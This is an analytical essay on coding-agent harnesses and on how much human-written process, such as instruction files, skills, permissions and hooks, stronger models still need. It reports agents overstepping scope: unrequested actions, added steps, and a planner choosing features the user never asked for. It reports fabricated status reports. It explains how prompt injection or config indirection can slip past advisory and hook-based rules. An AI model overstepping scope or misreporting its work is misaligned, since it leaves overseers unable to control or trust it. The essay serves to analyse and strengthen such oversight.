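# How Much Human-Written Process Coding Agents Still Need as Models Improve, and What Removing It Costs in Control

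## What surrounds the model in a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop on a software project, reading files, running commands and editing code until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, runs the loop, supplies the tools, selects the text the model receives and enforces permissions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as the model and harness together, because the model alone does not determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or how the outcome is validated.

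Much of what passes through a harness is human-written process. A team may keep a file of house rules in the repository, ask for a written specification before any code, require tests to be written before the code they check, or block certain commands until a person approves them. Each of these is a process layer, a human-written text or mechanism that prescribes how the agent should work, beyond the task itself. Developers disagree about how many layers stronger models still need. The answer may also depend on what a layer is for, since a rule that does nothing for code quality can still be the only thing that keeps an agent away from customer data.

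A coding agent can run with very little around the model. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and sorted their components into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, coordination of several agents, and ways to extend the system. The smallest harness, mini-SWE-agent, fits in roughly 100 lines. It has a loop, one prompt template, one tool (a command line), a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, at the other end, has 43 tools. They attribute the difference mainly to safety, error recovery, cost management and extensibility.

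### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a source file. The harness sends the model this request with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a description of each tool. The model replies with a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then sends requests to read auth.ts and its test file, edit auth.ts, and run the tests again. All three now pass. The model's next reply reports the fix and requests no tool, which ends the loop even though no one outside the model has confirmed that the work is done.

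Even this bare run contains a good deal of human-written process, because it uses Claude Code's default system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), that prompt includes instructions on scoping changes, deciding when to write code comments, handling security concerns, and running tests before declaring work complete.

Suppose the repository belongs to a team that has added its own layers. The model receives the team's instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, before the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order for Codex. The system message, tool definitions and base instructions come first, followed by a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run), the standing instructions of the user and the project, the working directory, and finally the request.

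The team may also have a specification, or spec, which is a written description of the behaviour the agent should implement. Here it might state that a login expires after thirty minutes and that the user then returns to the login page. Without a spec, the agent has to infer the intended behaviour from the tests and the existing code. The team could add a test-first rule, as in test-driven development (TDD), where a programmer writes one failing test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and repeats. If the three failing tests missed part of the bug, this rule would require the agent to write a fourth before changing auth.ts.

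The agent might load a skill at about the same point. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that the agent loads when it seems relevant. A debugging guide, for example, could be relevant once the failures appear.

Permissions determine whether the harness runs each tool call the model makes, prompts a person to approve it, or refuses it. A team might approve the test command in advance and require a person's consent for everything else. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

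A gate is a point where work cannot continue until a check passes or a person approves. Some gates come at the start of a task, as in Claude Code's plan mode, where the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing source files. Others come at the end, such as a hook that runs the whole test suite when the agent tries to finish. A hook is a script or other handler that the harness triggers at a fixed event.

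### What each added line costs

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the conversation with every call. By the last step of the bug fix, the prompt contains the system prompt, the instruction file, the request, the output of the first test run and the contents of both files. All of this must fit in the context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can use in one call, including both input and output.

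An instruction file of 2,000 tokens in a session of fifty calls is therefore sent fifty times, for a total of 100,000 tokens. This costs less than the total suggests, because providers cache the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuse the computation. The cached text still takes up space in the context window and still affects the model's behaviour. In a shared repository, every team adds lines and nobody deletes any. Anthropic warns that each line then loads for every engineer, relevant or not, and dilutes adherence to the instructions that matter. It advises keeping each file under 200 lines, and its *How Claude remembers your project* repeats this advice. The dilution is plausible, but the limit is a vendor's rule of thumb for its own product, and Anthropic does not measure the effect here. The harm from a new line also depends on the lines already there, since the model may choose arbitrarily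 between two contradictory rules.

When the window is nearly full in a long session, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, which can omit instructions the user typed early on. Rules in the instruction file at the root of the project take up space in the window, but they survive compaction in Claude Code because it re-reads that file from disk afterward.

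Unlike the instruction file, a skill doesn't load in full at the start of a session. The model sees only its name and description, and the full text loads when the agent or the user calls for it. The Agent Skills documentation lists the name and description at about 100 tokens and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the instructions. Twenty skills would therefore take about 2,000 tokens at the start, compared with up to 100,000 if they all loaded in full. But if a description is vague, the model may not open the skill when a task needs it. A convention that applies to every edit is therefore safer in the instruction file, while a release checklist can go in a skill. The format has still spread quickly, and Barbaste and colleagues found skills in nine of the eleven systems they studied.

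### Advisory and enforced rules

Most teams would want to tell an agent not to touch the production database, the live one that holds customers' data. The agent works in the developer's own terminal and, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, can do anything a person can do from the command line. If the developer's account can reach the production database, so can the agent, and it might plausibly look at real user records while working on a login bug.

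The simplest way to write the rule is to put "Do not touch the production database" in the instruction file. This is an advisory rule, text that works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* calls a comparable instruction "a request, not a guarantee". The model will usually comply, but Anthropic says it may not in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in a file the agent reads. The wording also leaves unclear whether a query that only reads data counts as touching the database.

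The same prohibition can also be written as a short program. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before each tool call can check whether the command contains the production database's address and, if it does, exit with a code that makes the harness block the command. This is an enforced rule, which software outside the model applies whether or not the model has understood the instruction or still has it in its context. An organisation can also put its hooks and permission rules in centrally managed settings, which a developer's own configuration cannot override.

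Enforced rules have different gaps. A hook that searches commands for an address will miss a script that reads the address from a configuration file, and it will block a harmless search for that address in the code. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from external servers have to enforce their own limits, so the sandbox does not restrict an agent that reaches the database through such a server. The strongest way to enforce the rule is probably outside the harness, by giving the agent credentials that the production database does not accept. Even then, the advisory sentence has some value, because the model can apply it to routes that the hook's author did not anticipate.

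Some mechanisms mix the two. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky. The harness carries out the verdict whatever the agent's model outputs, so the rule is enforced, but the verdict can be wrong in ways that a fixed list of forbidden commands cannot. Codex combines fixed policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and isolation by the operating system. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses from April and July 2026 and also report that policy on agents' behaviour is moving from prompt text into configuration. A policy set in configuration is not necessarily enforced, since a setting may only select which text the model receives.

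### Four things people mean by control

Developers may mean different things when they say they want to keep control of an agent. One is deciding what gets built. In the bug fix, someone has to choose how long a login lasts, and a spec or an approved plan records that choice. Another is deciding how the agent builds it, such as which libraries it uses or whether it writes tests before code. Instruction files and skills are mostly for this.

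Limits on the agent's actions are meant to keep it within its scope, the set of actions and changes that the user has authorised for the task. They matter even when the agent's plan and code are both good. Finally, the user needs to be able to check and correct the result. Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result in a file on the developer's machine, and takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit. The snapshots cover only file edits and cannot restore a row that the agent has deleted from a database, so remote systems have to be protected before the agent acts.

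| Process layer | When it takes effect | Advisory or enforced | Control it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Every model call | Advisory | How the agent builds |
| Instruction file | From the start of the session | Advisory | How the agent builds |
| Skill | When the agent or user loads it | Advisory | How the agent builds |
| Specification | With the request, or when the agent reads it | Advisory, except where tests encode it | What gets built |
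| Test-first rule | Before each change to the code | Usually advisory | How the agent builds; checking |
| Gate | At a fixed point in the work | Enforced, if software or a person holds the work back | What gets built; checking |
| Permission | Before each tool call | Enforced | Which actions the agent may take |

A hook at the end of the task can enforce only part of the test-first rule. It can require that all tests pass, but it cannot detect whether the agent wrote them before or after the code, so the order of work remains advice unless the team builds a stricter check. Layers can also serve a purpose that their wording does not mention. For example, a rule to make small, separate changes may determine whether a reviewer can follow what the agent did, even if it does not change the agent's success rate.

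### How a benchmark scores a patch

Much of the evidence on process layers comes from coding benchmarks, of which the SWE-bench family is the best known. A typical task starts from a bug that the developers of a real project have already fixed. The benchmark gives the agent the text of the bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix, and withholds the tests that check the fix. The agent works until it stops. A separate program then takes the agent's patch, meaning the set of changes to the code, and runs the hidden tests on it. (This program is also called a harness, but as Barbaste and colleagues point out, it wraps an agent in order to test it, where an agent's harness wraps a model in order to make it act.)

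The hidden tests include some that failed before the developers' fix and some that already passed. A task counts as solved only if all of them pass after the agent's change. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, and researchers give differences between two set-ups in percentage points. Small differences may be due to chance. For one comparison in *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a random sample of 300 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If the true pass rate is 50%, chance alone can move the result on a sample of that size by nearly 6 points in either direction. Running both set-ups on the same tasks, as Hu and colleagues did, usually reduces the uncertainty.

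This method is easy to repeat, and it does not depend on a reviewer's taste or the agent's own claim of success. But a patch can pass every hidden test and still be hard to maintain, duplicate an existing function, or break a naming convention that the tests do not check. A hidden test can also reject a sound solution if it checks a detail that the bug report did not mention. And because the bug report already specifies what the agent should build, the score provides little evidence of how useful a spec is in a project where nobody has decided what to build.

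Most unauthorised changes also don't affect the pass rate. An edit to an unrelated file doesn't lower it if no test depends on that file, and a command the agent ran may leave no trace in the patch. Hu and colleagues ran their SWE-bench Pro tasks in isolated containers without network access, which is sensible practice for an experiment. The agent can't reach a production database from such a container, so the rule that protects the database could not raise the pass rate.

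## Why better models might need less process, and why they might not

Many process layers begin as fixes for a model's mistakes. For example, an agent declares a bug fixed without running the tests, so someone adds a line telling it to run them. If the next model runs the tests unprompted, the line still takes up context in every call but no longer changes anything. Anthropic writes in an engineering post on long-running coding agents that "every component in a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do", and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. Its engineers used to restart their agent with a fresh context, but dropped the mechanism when a newer model no longer needed it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to ask what they can stop doing.

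### The bitter lesson

The argument is older than coding agents. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that rely on researchers' built-in knowledge. In chess, researchers had tried to encode human understanding, but it was deep search that defeated the world champion in 1997. Go followed about twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In each case, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and eventually search and learning overtook it because computation had become much cheaper.

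For coding agents, the procedures people write would be the built-in knowledge, and training would be the general method. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) makes this connection after comparing simple and elaborate agents on machine-learning engineering tasks. Developers now train models inside an agent loop and reward them for planning, running and debugging code over many turns. The paper suggests that such a model has already learned what a harness used to supply, including what to try next, how to recover from a failed step and when to stop.

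Brilliantov and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from the DeepSeek V4 models. The preview versions did about equally well whether they wrote a whole program in one reply or worked as agents with files and a command line. The final versions had comparable base models but much more agent training, and they did clearly better as agents. This suggests that training helps a model use an agent's tools. It doesn't settle whether the trained model also needs fewer instructions, and Brilliantov and colleagues present the whole idea as a hypothesis for future work.

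Sutton's essay is also a limited guide for software teams. It concerns research over decades, and Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which is the period a team usually plans for. Search could also find better chess moves because the rules of chess define winning, whereas no such rule determines whether a login should last thirty minutes or a day.

### The scaffold-capability frontier

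Barbaste and colleagues make the argument more precise with what they call the scaffold-capability frontier, which plots one model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks against the complexity of its harness. They expect a roughly concave curve. With no loop and no tools, the agent cannot work at all. Adding a few basic parts, such as a command line, a way to read and write files and an instruction file, raises success steeply. The curve then flattens, and further work on the harness improves safety, ease of use and extensibility more than task completion.

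Barbaste and colleagues describe this as a guiding intuition and "a hypothesis to be tested". A test would need a fixed model, a fixed set of tasks, a measure of complexity (such as lines of code or number of tools) and a target success rate. The minimum viable harness would be the simplest one that reaches the target. They did not run this experiment. They expect the minimum to vary by task, since a change across many files may need better tools than a bug fix in one.

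The curve holds the model fixed, so it doesn't predict what happens when the model improves. The case for removing process also depends on stronger models reaching the flat part of the curve with simpler harnesses. That is plausible, and it fits the 100-line mini-SWE-agent's self-reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

The curve also represents complexity as a single quantity, although some components help and others do harm. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues on an automatically evolved harness. Its tools added 3.3 percentage points to the score, its middleware 2.2 and its long-term memory 5.6, while its system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3.

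### A break-even model

A small model can illustrate how that balance shifts as agents improve. Its numbers are invented. Let p be the share of tasks the agent passes without a given layer. The layer rescues a share r of the tasks the agent would otherwise fail, and it spoils a share h of those it would otherwise pass. A debugging guide, for example, might rescue one task by pointing the agent to the right log file, and spoil another by sending it through a long procedure for a one-line bug. The change in the pass rate is:

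net gain = r(1 − p) − hp

With r = 0.20 and h = 0.05, the results for 100 tasks are:

| Passed without the layer | Failures rescued | Passes spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 of 60 | 2 of 40 | +10 points |
| 80 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 2 of 10 | 4.5 of 90 | −2.5 points |

The layer rescues the same share of failures and spoils the same share of passes in every row. It becomes harmful as the agent improves because there are fewer failures to rescue and more passes to spoil. The gain is zero at p = r/(r + h), which is 0.8 here. If the layer spoiled only 1% of passes, this break-even point would rise to about 0.95. If it spoiled none, it could never lower the pass rate, though it would still use tokens.

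A shrinking gain is therefore weak evidence that a layer has stopped working, since this one rescues a fifth of the failures throughout. *PACE* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, similarly warns that gains measured in points shrink near the top of the scale, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could run the same tasks with and without the layer and count the rescued and spoiled tasks separately. Each task would need repeated runs, because an agent can pass it once and fail it the next time with the same set-up.

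The closest measured comparison is with teams of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Dividing the work among several agents brought diminishing returns once a single agent's score passed about 45%. The effects ranged from a gain of 80.8% on a financial benchmark to a loss of 70.0% on a planning benchmark. Kim and colleagues attribute this range to how easily each task splits into parts. The 45% figure may not be a true threshold. As *PACE* points out, the high and low baselines in existing studies come from different benchmarks, and a team can appear to help only because it uses more computation.

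Among other simplifications, the break-even model treats r and h as fixed, although both probably vary with the agent. A stronger agent's remaining failures tend to be harder, so a simple reminder may rescue fewer of them. If r fell to 0.05 and h stayed the same, the break-even point would drop from 0.8 to 0.5. The effect on h is harder to guess, because a stronger agent might ignore a rule that doesn't fit the case, or follow it more literally and do more damage.

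A team with a better model may also start giving it harder tasks. If it passes only half of them (p = 0.5), the original layer is worth 7.5 points again. An average pass rate can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose the agent passes 95% of one half of a team's tasks and 45% of the other. Using the layer everywhere gains 2.5 points overall, while using it only on the harder half gains about 4.4. Anthropic similarly concluded that a separate agent to check the first one's work was worth using only on tasks the model couldn't do reliably alone. A team can get some of this selectivity by moving a layer from the instruction file into a skill.

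### Missing ability and missing information

Whether a better model needs less process also depends on why the agent fails. It may have all the information it needs but lack the ability to do the task, or it may lack a fact that the right answer depends on. Finding the faulty line in the login code takes ability. Knowing that a login should expire after thirty minutes takes information, and if nobody has written it down, even a perfect programmer would have to ask. Better training can supply the ability, but not a decision that the team made last week or has not made yet. This is the main reason to expect that agents will still need some written process, however much models improve.

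But a stronger agent could find much of this information itself by reading the tests and the commit history, noticing that another part of the product uses thirty minutes, or asking the user. Instructions that repeat what the repository already shows may therefore become unnecessary, just as reminders to run the tests do. The next round of training can fill other gaps. Anthropic had to add instructions on how to build AI agents into an application because Claude's training data had little on that recent subject, and a later model may not need them.

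That leaves preferences nobody has recorded. A better model will make better guesses about what teams usually want, but it can't know that a particular team is an exception. The team may not notice a wrong guess unless it reviews a plan or spec that includes the guess.

In practice, ability and information are hard to separate. When an Anthropic engineer had Claude design web pages, the default designs were competent but bland. The engineer wrote criteria for design quality and originality, weighted these above technical craft, and used scored examples to align the evaluating agent with their own preferences. The designs became more distinctive. Some of the improvement must have come from telling Claude what this engineer liked, which no model could have known. Some may have come from correcting a weakness that later models won't have, but we can't tell how much from one engineer's account.

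More process does not help if it fails to supply the missing information. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a simulated user held facts that the agents needed and revealed them turn by turn, so a planner could not divide up the work in advance. A single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested. The result is weaker evidence against coordination in general, because only two settings had a single-agent score clearly below 45%, where coordination should help most, and because the planner could not see descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about.

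### Harder tasks and higher prices

Defenders of process also argue that people give stronger models harder work. Anthropic's engineer expects the set of useful harness component combinations to shift rather than shrink, because a better model allows harnesses for tasks that were previously out of reach. This is a good argument for building new layers but a weak one for keeping old ones, since a layer designed for last year's failures may not address new failures. The argument also doesn't apply to a team whose work stays the same. If most of its tasks are routine bug fixes, its pass rate rises with each model, and the case for removing process gets stronger.

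Another argument is about price. *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* (Breunig, 2026) compares work on coding harnesses to optimising code before the mid-2000s, when programmers had little reason to do it because a processor twice as fast would arrive within eighteen months. Until recently, harness work seemed similarly wasteful to Breunig because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less and hide most of the problems. Then Anthropic released Fable, which was excellent but so expensive that developers began to ask which work needed it. By his estimate, GLM 5.2 costs about a ninth as much as Fable and is good enough for most rote coding, especially with good context. Breunig often works out a design with Fable and then hands a written brief to GLM.

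Breunig's argument would weaken if prices fell until everyone could use the largest models for everything. He answers that the same savings will make smaller models cheaper too. The price ratio may then hold, but it matters less once both prices are small compared with a developer's salary. Breunig also worked out the brief in conversation with Fable, so his own practice is mixed evidence for human-written process.

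Spending data are at least consistent with his account. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, cites billing data from companies that use Ramp credit cards. In July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models and the older Opus 4.8 for 28.0%. Price may not be the only reason, since Breunig says Fable's access controls and data-retention requirements also deter companies.

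A cheaper model can still cost more per solved task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task among three harnesses whose pass rates differed by no more than 8 points. A gap that large could outweigh a ninefold difference in price. A team that adds process to support a cheaper model therefore has to count the tokens the process uses, as well as the time people spend finding and repairing the additional failures.

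### Control without a higher pass rate

The last argument for process is that it gives people control. A spec or a permission rule can be worth keeping for that reason even if the model would complete the task equally well without it.

A model good enough to do the work unaided may also respect a limit stated in one sentence, but this is an empirical question that success at coding tasks doesn't settle. Control also has drawbacks. Approvals take people's time, and a tired reviewer may approve everything. Anyone who defends a rule as a form of control should therefore be able to say what it lets people steer, prevent or check.

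As models improve, a team can delete reminders they no longer need, such as one to run the tests, but it may have to strengthen restrictions that have become too weak. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as access tokens, the credentials that open other services. A prompt injection could have persuaded Claude to read them. The usual remedy is to limit what each token permits, but this relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, which becomes less safe as Claude improves. The engineers instead put the tokens where the code could not reach them.

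### Predictions that evidence can test

The arguments on both sides lead to different expectations about what experiments and records of real use should find:

- **Ability.** If a layer compensates for a weakness, its benefit should shrink on the same tasks as models improve, and it may become a loss. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) states a similar hypothesis, that frontier models will show smaller differences between harnesses than mid-tier models. To show that the layer itself has lost its effect, the share of failures it rescues would also have to fall.
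- **Difficulty.** With the model held fixed, the same layer should help more on tasks the agent often fails than on tasks it usually passes. If it helps equally little on both, the harder-tasks argument does not save it.
- **Information.** Text that states facts missing from the repository should keep its value across models, while text that repeats what the agent can find should lose it. Testing this takes tasks whose descriptions leave those facts out.
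- **Cost.** A cheaper model with good supporting text should come close to a stronger model without it, at a lower total cost once the extra tokens and the time spent on repairs are included.
- **Control.** If a limit matters, removing it should increase the number of unauthorised actions, which researchers have to count separately from the pass rate. If stronger models keep to written limits more reliably, advisory rules can do more of the work. If they instead find more ways around restrictions, teams will need more enforced rules even as they delete other instructions.

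## What agent developers removed when new models arrived

Companies that build coding agents have to decide with every new model which parts of their harness to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of such decisions in 2026, as did Jesse Vincent, the developer of Superpowers, a collection of skills for coding agents. These accounts can show which parts the builders found they could remove, on their own tasks and by their own measures. They are much weaker evidence of what another team can remove, and none compares the number of unauthorised actions before and after a change.

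### Three versions of one harness

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications over several hours without human intervention. Its first version ran on Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled. Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The harness therefore used context resets, which cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. The resets added complexity, tokens and delay to every run.

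The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and the engineer dropped the resets, which Anthropic later called "dead weight" on that model. Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than Opus models, so the improvement may be partly due to Opus 4.5's size as well as its newer generation.

The engineer also added parts at this stage. Users of the first version had to write a detailed spec, but now a planner agent wrote the spec from a prompt of one to four sentences. A generator agent built the application in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agent agreed on how to tell that the feature was done. After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded the result. The sprint failed if any grade fell below a threshold.

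| Part of the harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Used | Dropped | Not used |
| One feature at a time | Used | Used, as sprints | Dropped |
| Spec | User writes it | Planner agent writes it | Planner agent writes it |
| Separate evaluator | None | Checks every sprint | Checks at the end |

The engineer compared the Opus 4.5 version of the harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much. In the single agent's program, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness's program worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

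That is a large difference in the most important feature, but it comes from one pair of runs, and the person who built the harness judged them. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of spending 20 times as much. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same budget, perhaps by running it 20 times and keeping the best result.

The engineer next tried to simplify the harness, at first by cutting it back radically and trying several new ideas at once. The results were worse than the original's, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then began removing one part at a time and reviewing the effect. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the engineer removed the sprints first. The new model built coherently for over two hours without them.

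The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but ran at the end. The engineer tested the new version by requesting a browser-based music production program, and the run took about 4 hours and $124 in tokens. The evaluator found that the program looked impressive, but that users could not drag clips along the timeline and the instruments had no controls. In a second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound.

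These gaps are good evidence that the evaluator was still useful on a build of this size. The evidence that the sprints were unnecessary is weaker. The engineer ran the old and new harnesses on different requests with different models and published no common score, so we can't tell whether sprints would have produced a working record button sooner.

Removing one part at a time can also fail to reveal that two parts do the same job. If sprints and a final evaluation would each catch most unfinished features, removing either one would change little, but removing both could do serious damage. This may partly explain why the radical cut failed and the single removals succeeded, although that cut also included new ideas and probably ran on the older model.

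The decision to keep the planner is weak evidence for specs written by people. From a one-sentence request for a game maker, the planner produced a spec with 16 features, including music, an AI-assisted level designer and shareable links, none of which the user had asked for. The engineer had told it to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI. That makes for a better demonstration, but a team that has to maintain the result may not want all 16 features. The planner decided what to build instead of the user, and the harness, which was meant to run without human intervention, had no step where the user could overrule it.

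### Four-fifths of a system prompt

In July 2026, Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Shihipar reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" from the change.

One of the old rules for Claude was to "default to writing no comments" and keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic knew this was sometimes wrong, since complex code may need a longer explanation and some users like comments, but accepted this because older models' comments were often incorrect. In the new prompt, Anthropic replaced the rule with "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and an instruction to match the existing comment density, naming and idiom.

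The replacement is still a human-written rule about how the agent should build software. The details depend on the repository, so the agent will add more comments to a project only if it is already heavily commented. A team that dislikes its old habits will have to tell the agent so in its instruction file.

Shihipar's main argument for the cut is that the rules had begun to conflict. In transcripts of Anthropic's own use, the system prompt, skills and user could give Claude different instructions about documentation within a single request. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so. Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, gave another example in Willison's interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). The old prompt told Claude always to verify changes to a user interface, which is wasteful when only one word has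 changed. The team softened this to running the application after larger changes. Wu conceded that the new wording is probably not good either, because it doesn't define "large".

The break-even model also applies to rules of this kind. A rule that is right 90% of the time helps a model that would otherwise get most cases wrong, but it does net harm once the model would get more than 90% of them right by itself. Anthropic's practice fits this pattern, since according to Wu it gives the short prompt only to its strongest models and still gives the older ones the full text.

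OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a passage that Willison quotes, it recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. It reports that, in a sample of internal coding runs, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. Anthropic claims only that its removals caused no loss. Both claims rest on the companies' internal tests.

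### How much "no measurable loss" can establish

Anthropic has not published the evaluations behind its claim of "no measurable loss", or the smallest loss they could have detected. The claim could mean that nothing changed, or that the test was too coarse to detect the change. A suite of a few hundred tasks could easily miss a drop of 2 or 3 points. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a change to the prompt improved the output, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence".

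Adjusting a prompt for a new model can lower quality in ways that initial tests miss, as happened at Anthropic in April 2026. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the line went out to users on April 16. By then Anthropic was investigating complaints about quality, which turned out to have two other causes as well. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the team removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

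A single added sentence made the agent worse at coding, and weeks of testing missed the problem. This is a good reason both to keep prompts short and to doubt a report that a change caused no loss. Anthropic promised afterwards to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt and to keep testing individual lines. It therefore probably tested the July reduction more strictly than the April sentence, though it has not published the results.

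The 80% figure also overstates how much process disappeared. Anthropic moved the old prompt's detailed instructions on code review and verification into skills, and some of its advice about tools into the tool descriptions. People still have to write and maintain these instructions, and an agent that fails to load the verification skill will work without the instructions in it.

The larger gap in the evidence about control is in what Anthropic measured. Shihipar explains that the early prompt used strong wording to avoid worst cases such as deleted files. Yet his example is about comments and planning documents, and he doesn't report how often deletions or other destructive actions happened before and after the cut. Wu told Willison that the team's evaluations start from capability, meaning whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests when given a complete description of the task. The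 team is adding tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping to ask whether to continue, but she said these don't yet cover everything. A coding evaluation could therefore show no loss even if a rare but serious mistake became twice as common.

Almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, according to Wu, so a classifier checks the agent's actions whatever the system prompt contains. A team that copied the short prompt but ran the agent without such a check would be taking a risk that most Anthropic staff don't take.

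Shihipar doesn't argue for removing every constraint either. He advises teams not to make skills too restrictive "except in highly important areas", but doesn't define these areas. They would presumably include production data and login credentials. He also recommends that skills and instruction files record what is particular to the team, such as an unusual rule about where type definitions go, and omit what Claude can learn from the repository. This matches the prediction that supplying information the model lacks will remain valuable as models improve.

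### Advice for moving to Fable 5

In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic gives its customers similar advice about their own files. It says skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for this one and can make its output worse. Anthropic offers no figures, so independent trials of skills are a better guide to the size of the effect. It tells teams to consider removing older instructions if the model does better without them, which they can only find out by running the same tasks with and without them.

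The same guide also suggests adding many instructions. Fable 5 sometimes takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or creating backup branches, so Anthropic suggests telling it to report its findings and stop when the user is only describing a problem. Anthropic also suggests telling the model to check that the evidence supports the specific action before it runs a command that deletes something, restarts a system or edits its configuration. Another suggested instruction tells it to pause for the user before doing anything destructive or irreversible, or making a real change of scope.

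Opus 5 needs similar limits. Anthropic, its developer, warns that the model can add steps to a task or use its own judgement about what the task should be, and recommends stating the scope when the task is narrow. The warnings establish that the problem exists, but Anthropic doesn't report how often agents exceed their scope.

One of the new instructions for Fable 5 is to check each claim in a status report against a tool result from the same session, and to state plainly when tests fail or when it has skipped a step. In Anthropic's testing, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The instruction could be worth keeping even if it never changed the pass rate, because the report may be the only part of the work that someone returning after several hours reads closely.

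The text Anthropic wants to remove mostly tells the model how to do its work, while much of what it suggests adding tells the model when to stop, what to leave alone and what evidence to show. The additions can be brief because, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 follows a general instruction about as well as a list of cases. They are all advisory, so a team that depends on the model pausing before a destructive command would still need a permission rule to enforce the pause.

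### Superpowers, measured and shortened

Vincent's reports on Superpowers are anecdotes about his own product, but they describe individual cuts in more detail than Anthropic's reports do. Superpowers makes an agent plan at length, write tests before code, and hand each task to a subagent, a separate agent that the main one starts for part of the work. Users complained that this was slow and used too many tokens. When Fable came out in June 2026, Vincent had it measure the workflow and look for savings, as he describes in *Superpowers 6* (2026), on his blog Massively Parallel Procrastination.

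Two of the largest savings came from changing how agents reviewed code. One reviewer had checked whether the code did exactly what the task required, and another had checked its quality. Combining them saved about 15% in time and tokens on Vincent's tests. The reviewers had also followed written instructions to find the relevant changes in the project's history. A script that prepared those changes in advance saved another 10%. Together with better guidance on which model to use for each task, these improvements made builds up to 50% faster and 60% cheaper.

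None of these changes removed the planning, the test-first rule or the review. Vincent made the workflow cheaper, but his post does not compare it with having no workflow. His claim that quality stayed the same rests on limited evidence. In one round of experiments, the most promising configuration passed two of three checks that used planted defects. Fable's report attributed the failure to variation between reviewers and a strict judge, and said a larger set of checks was still due before release.

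Some cuts made things worse. When Fable limited how much the coordinating agent could think, turns rose from 92 to 138 and output doubled. A word limit on plans reduced their test content by 62%. Some measurements were also wrong or misleading at first. Fable corrected three errors in its own scoring, one of which had made a 41% saving look like 74%. Vincent's first tests on Codex showed no improvement, but they had been running an old version of Superpowers.

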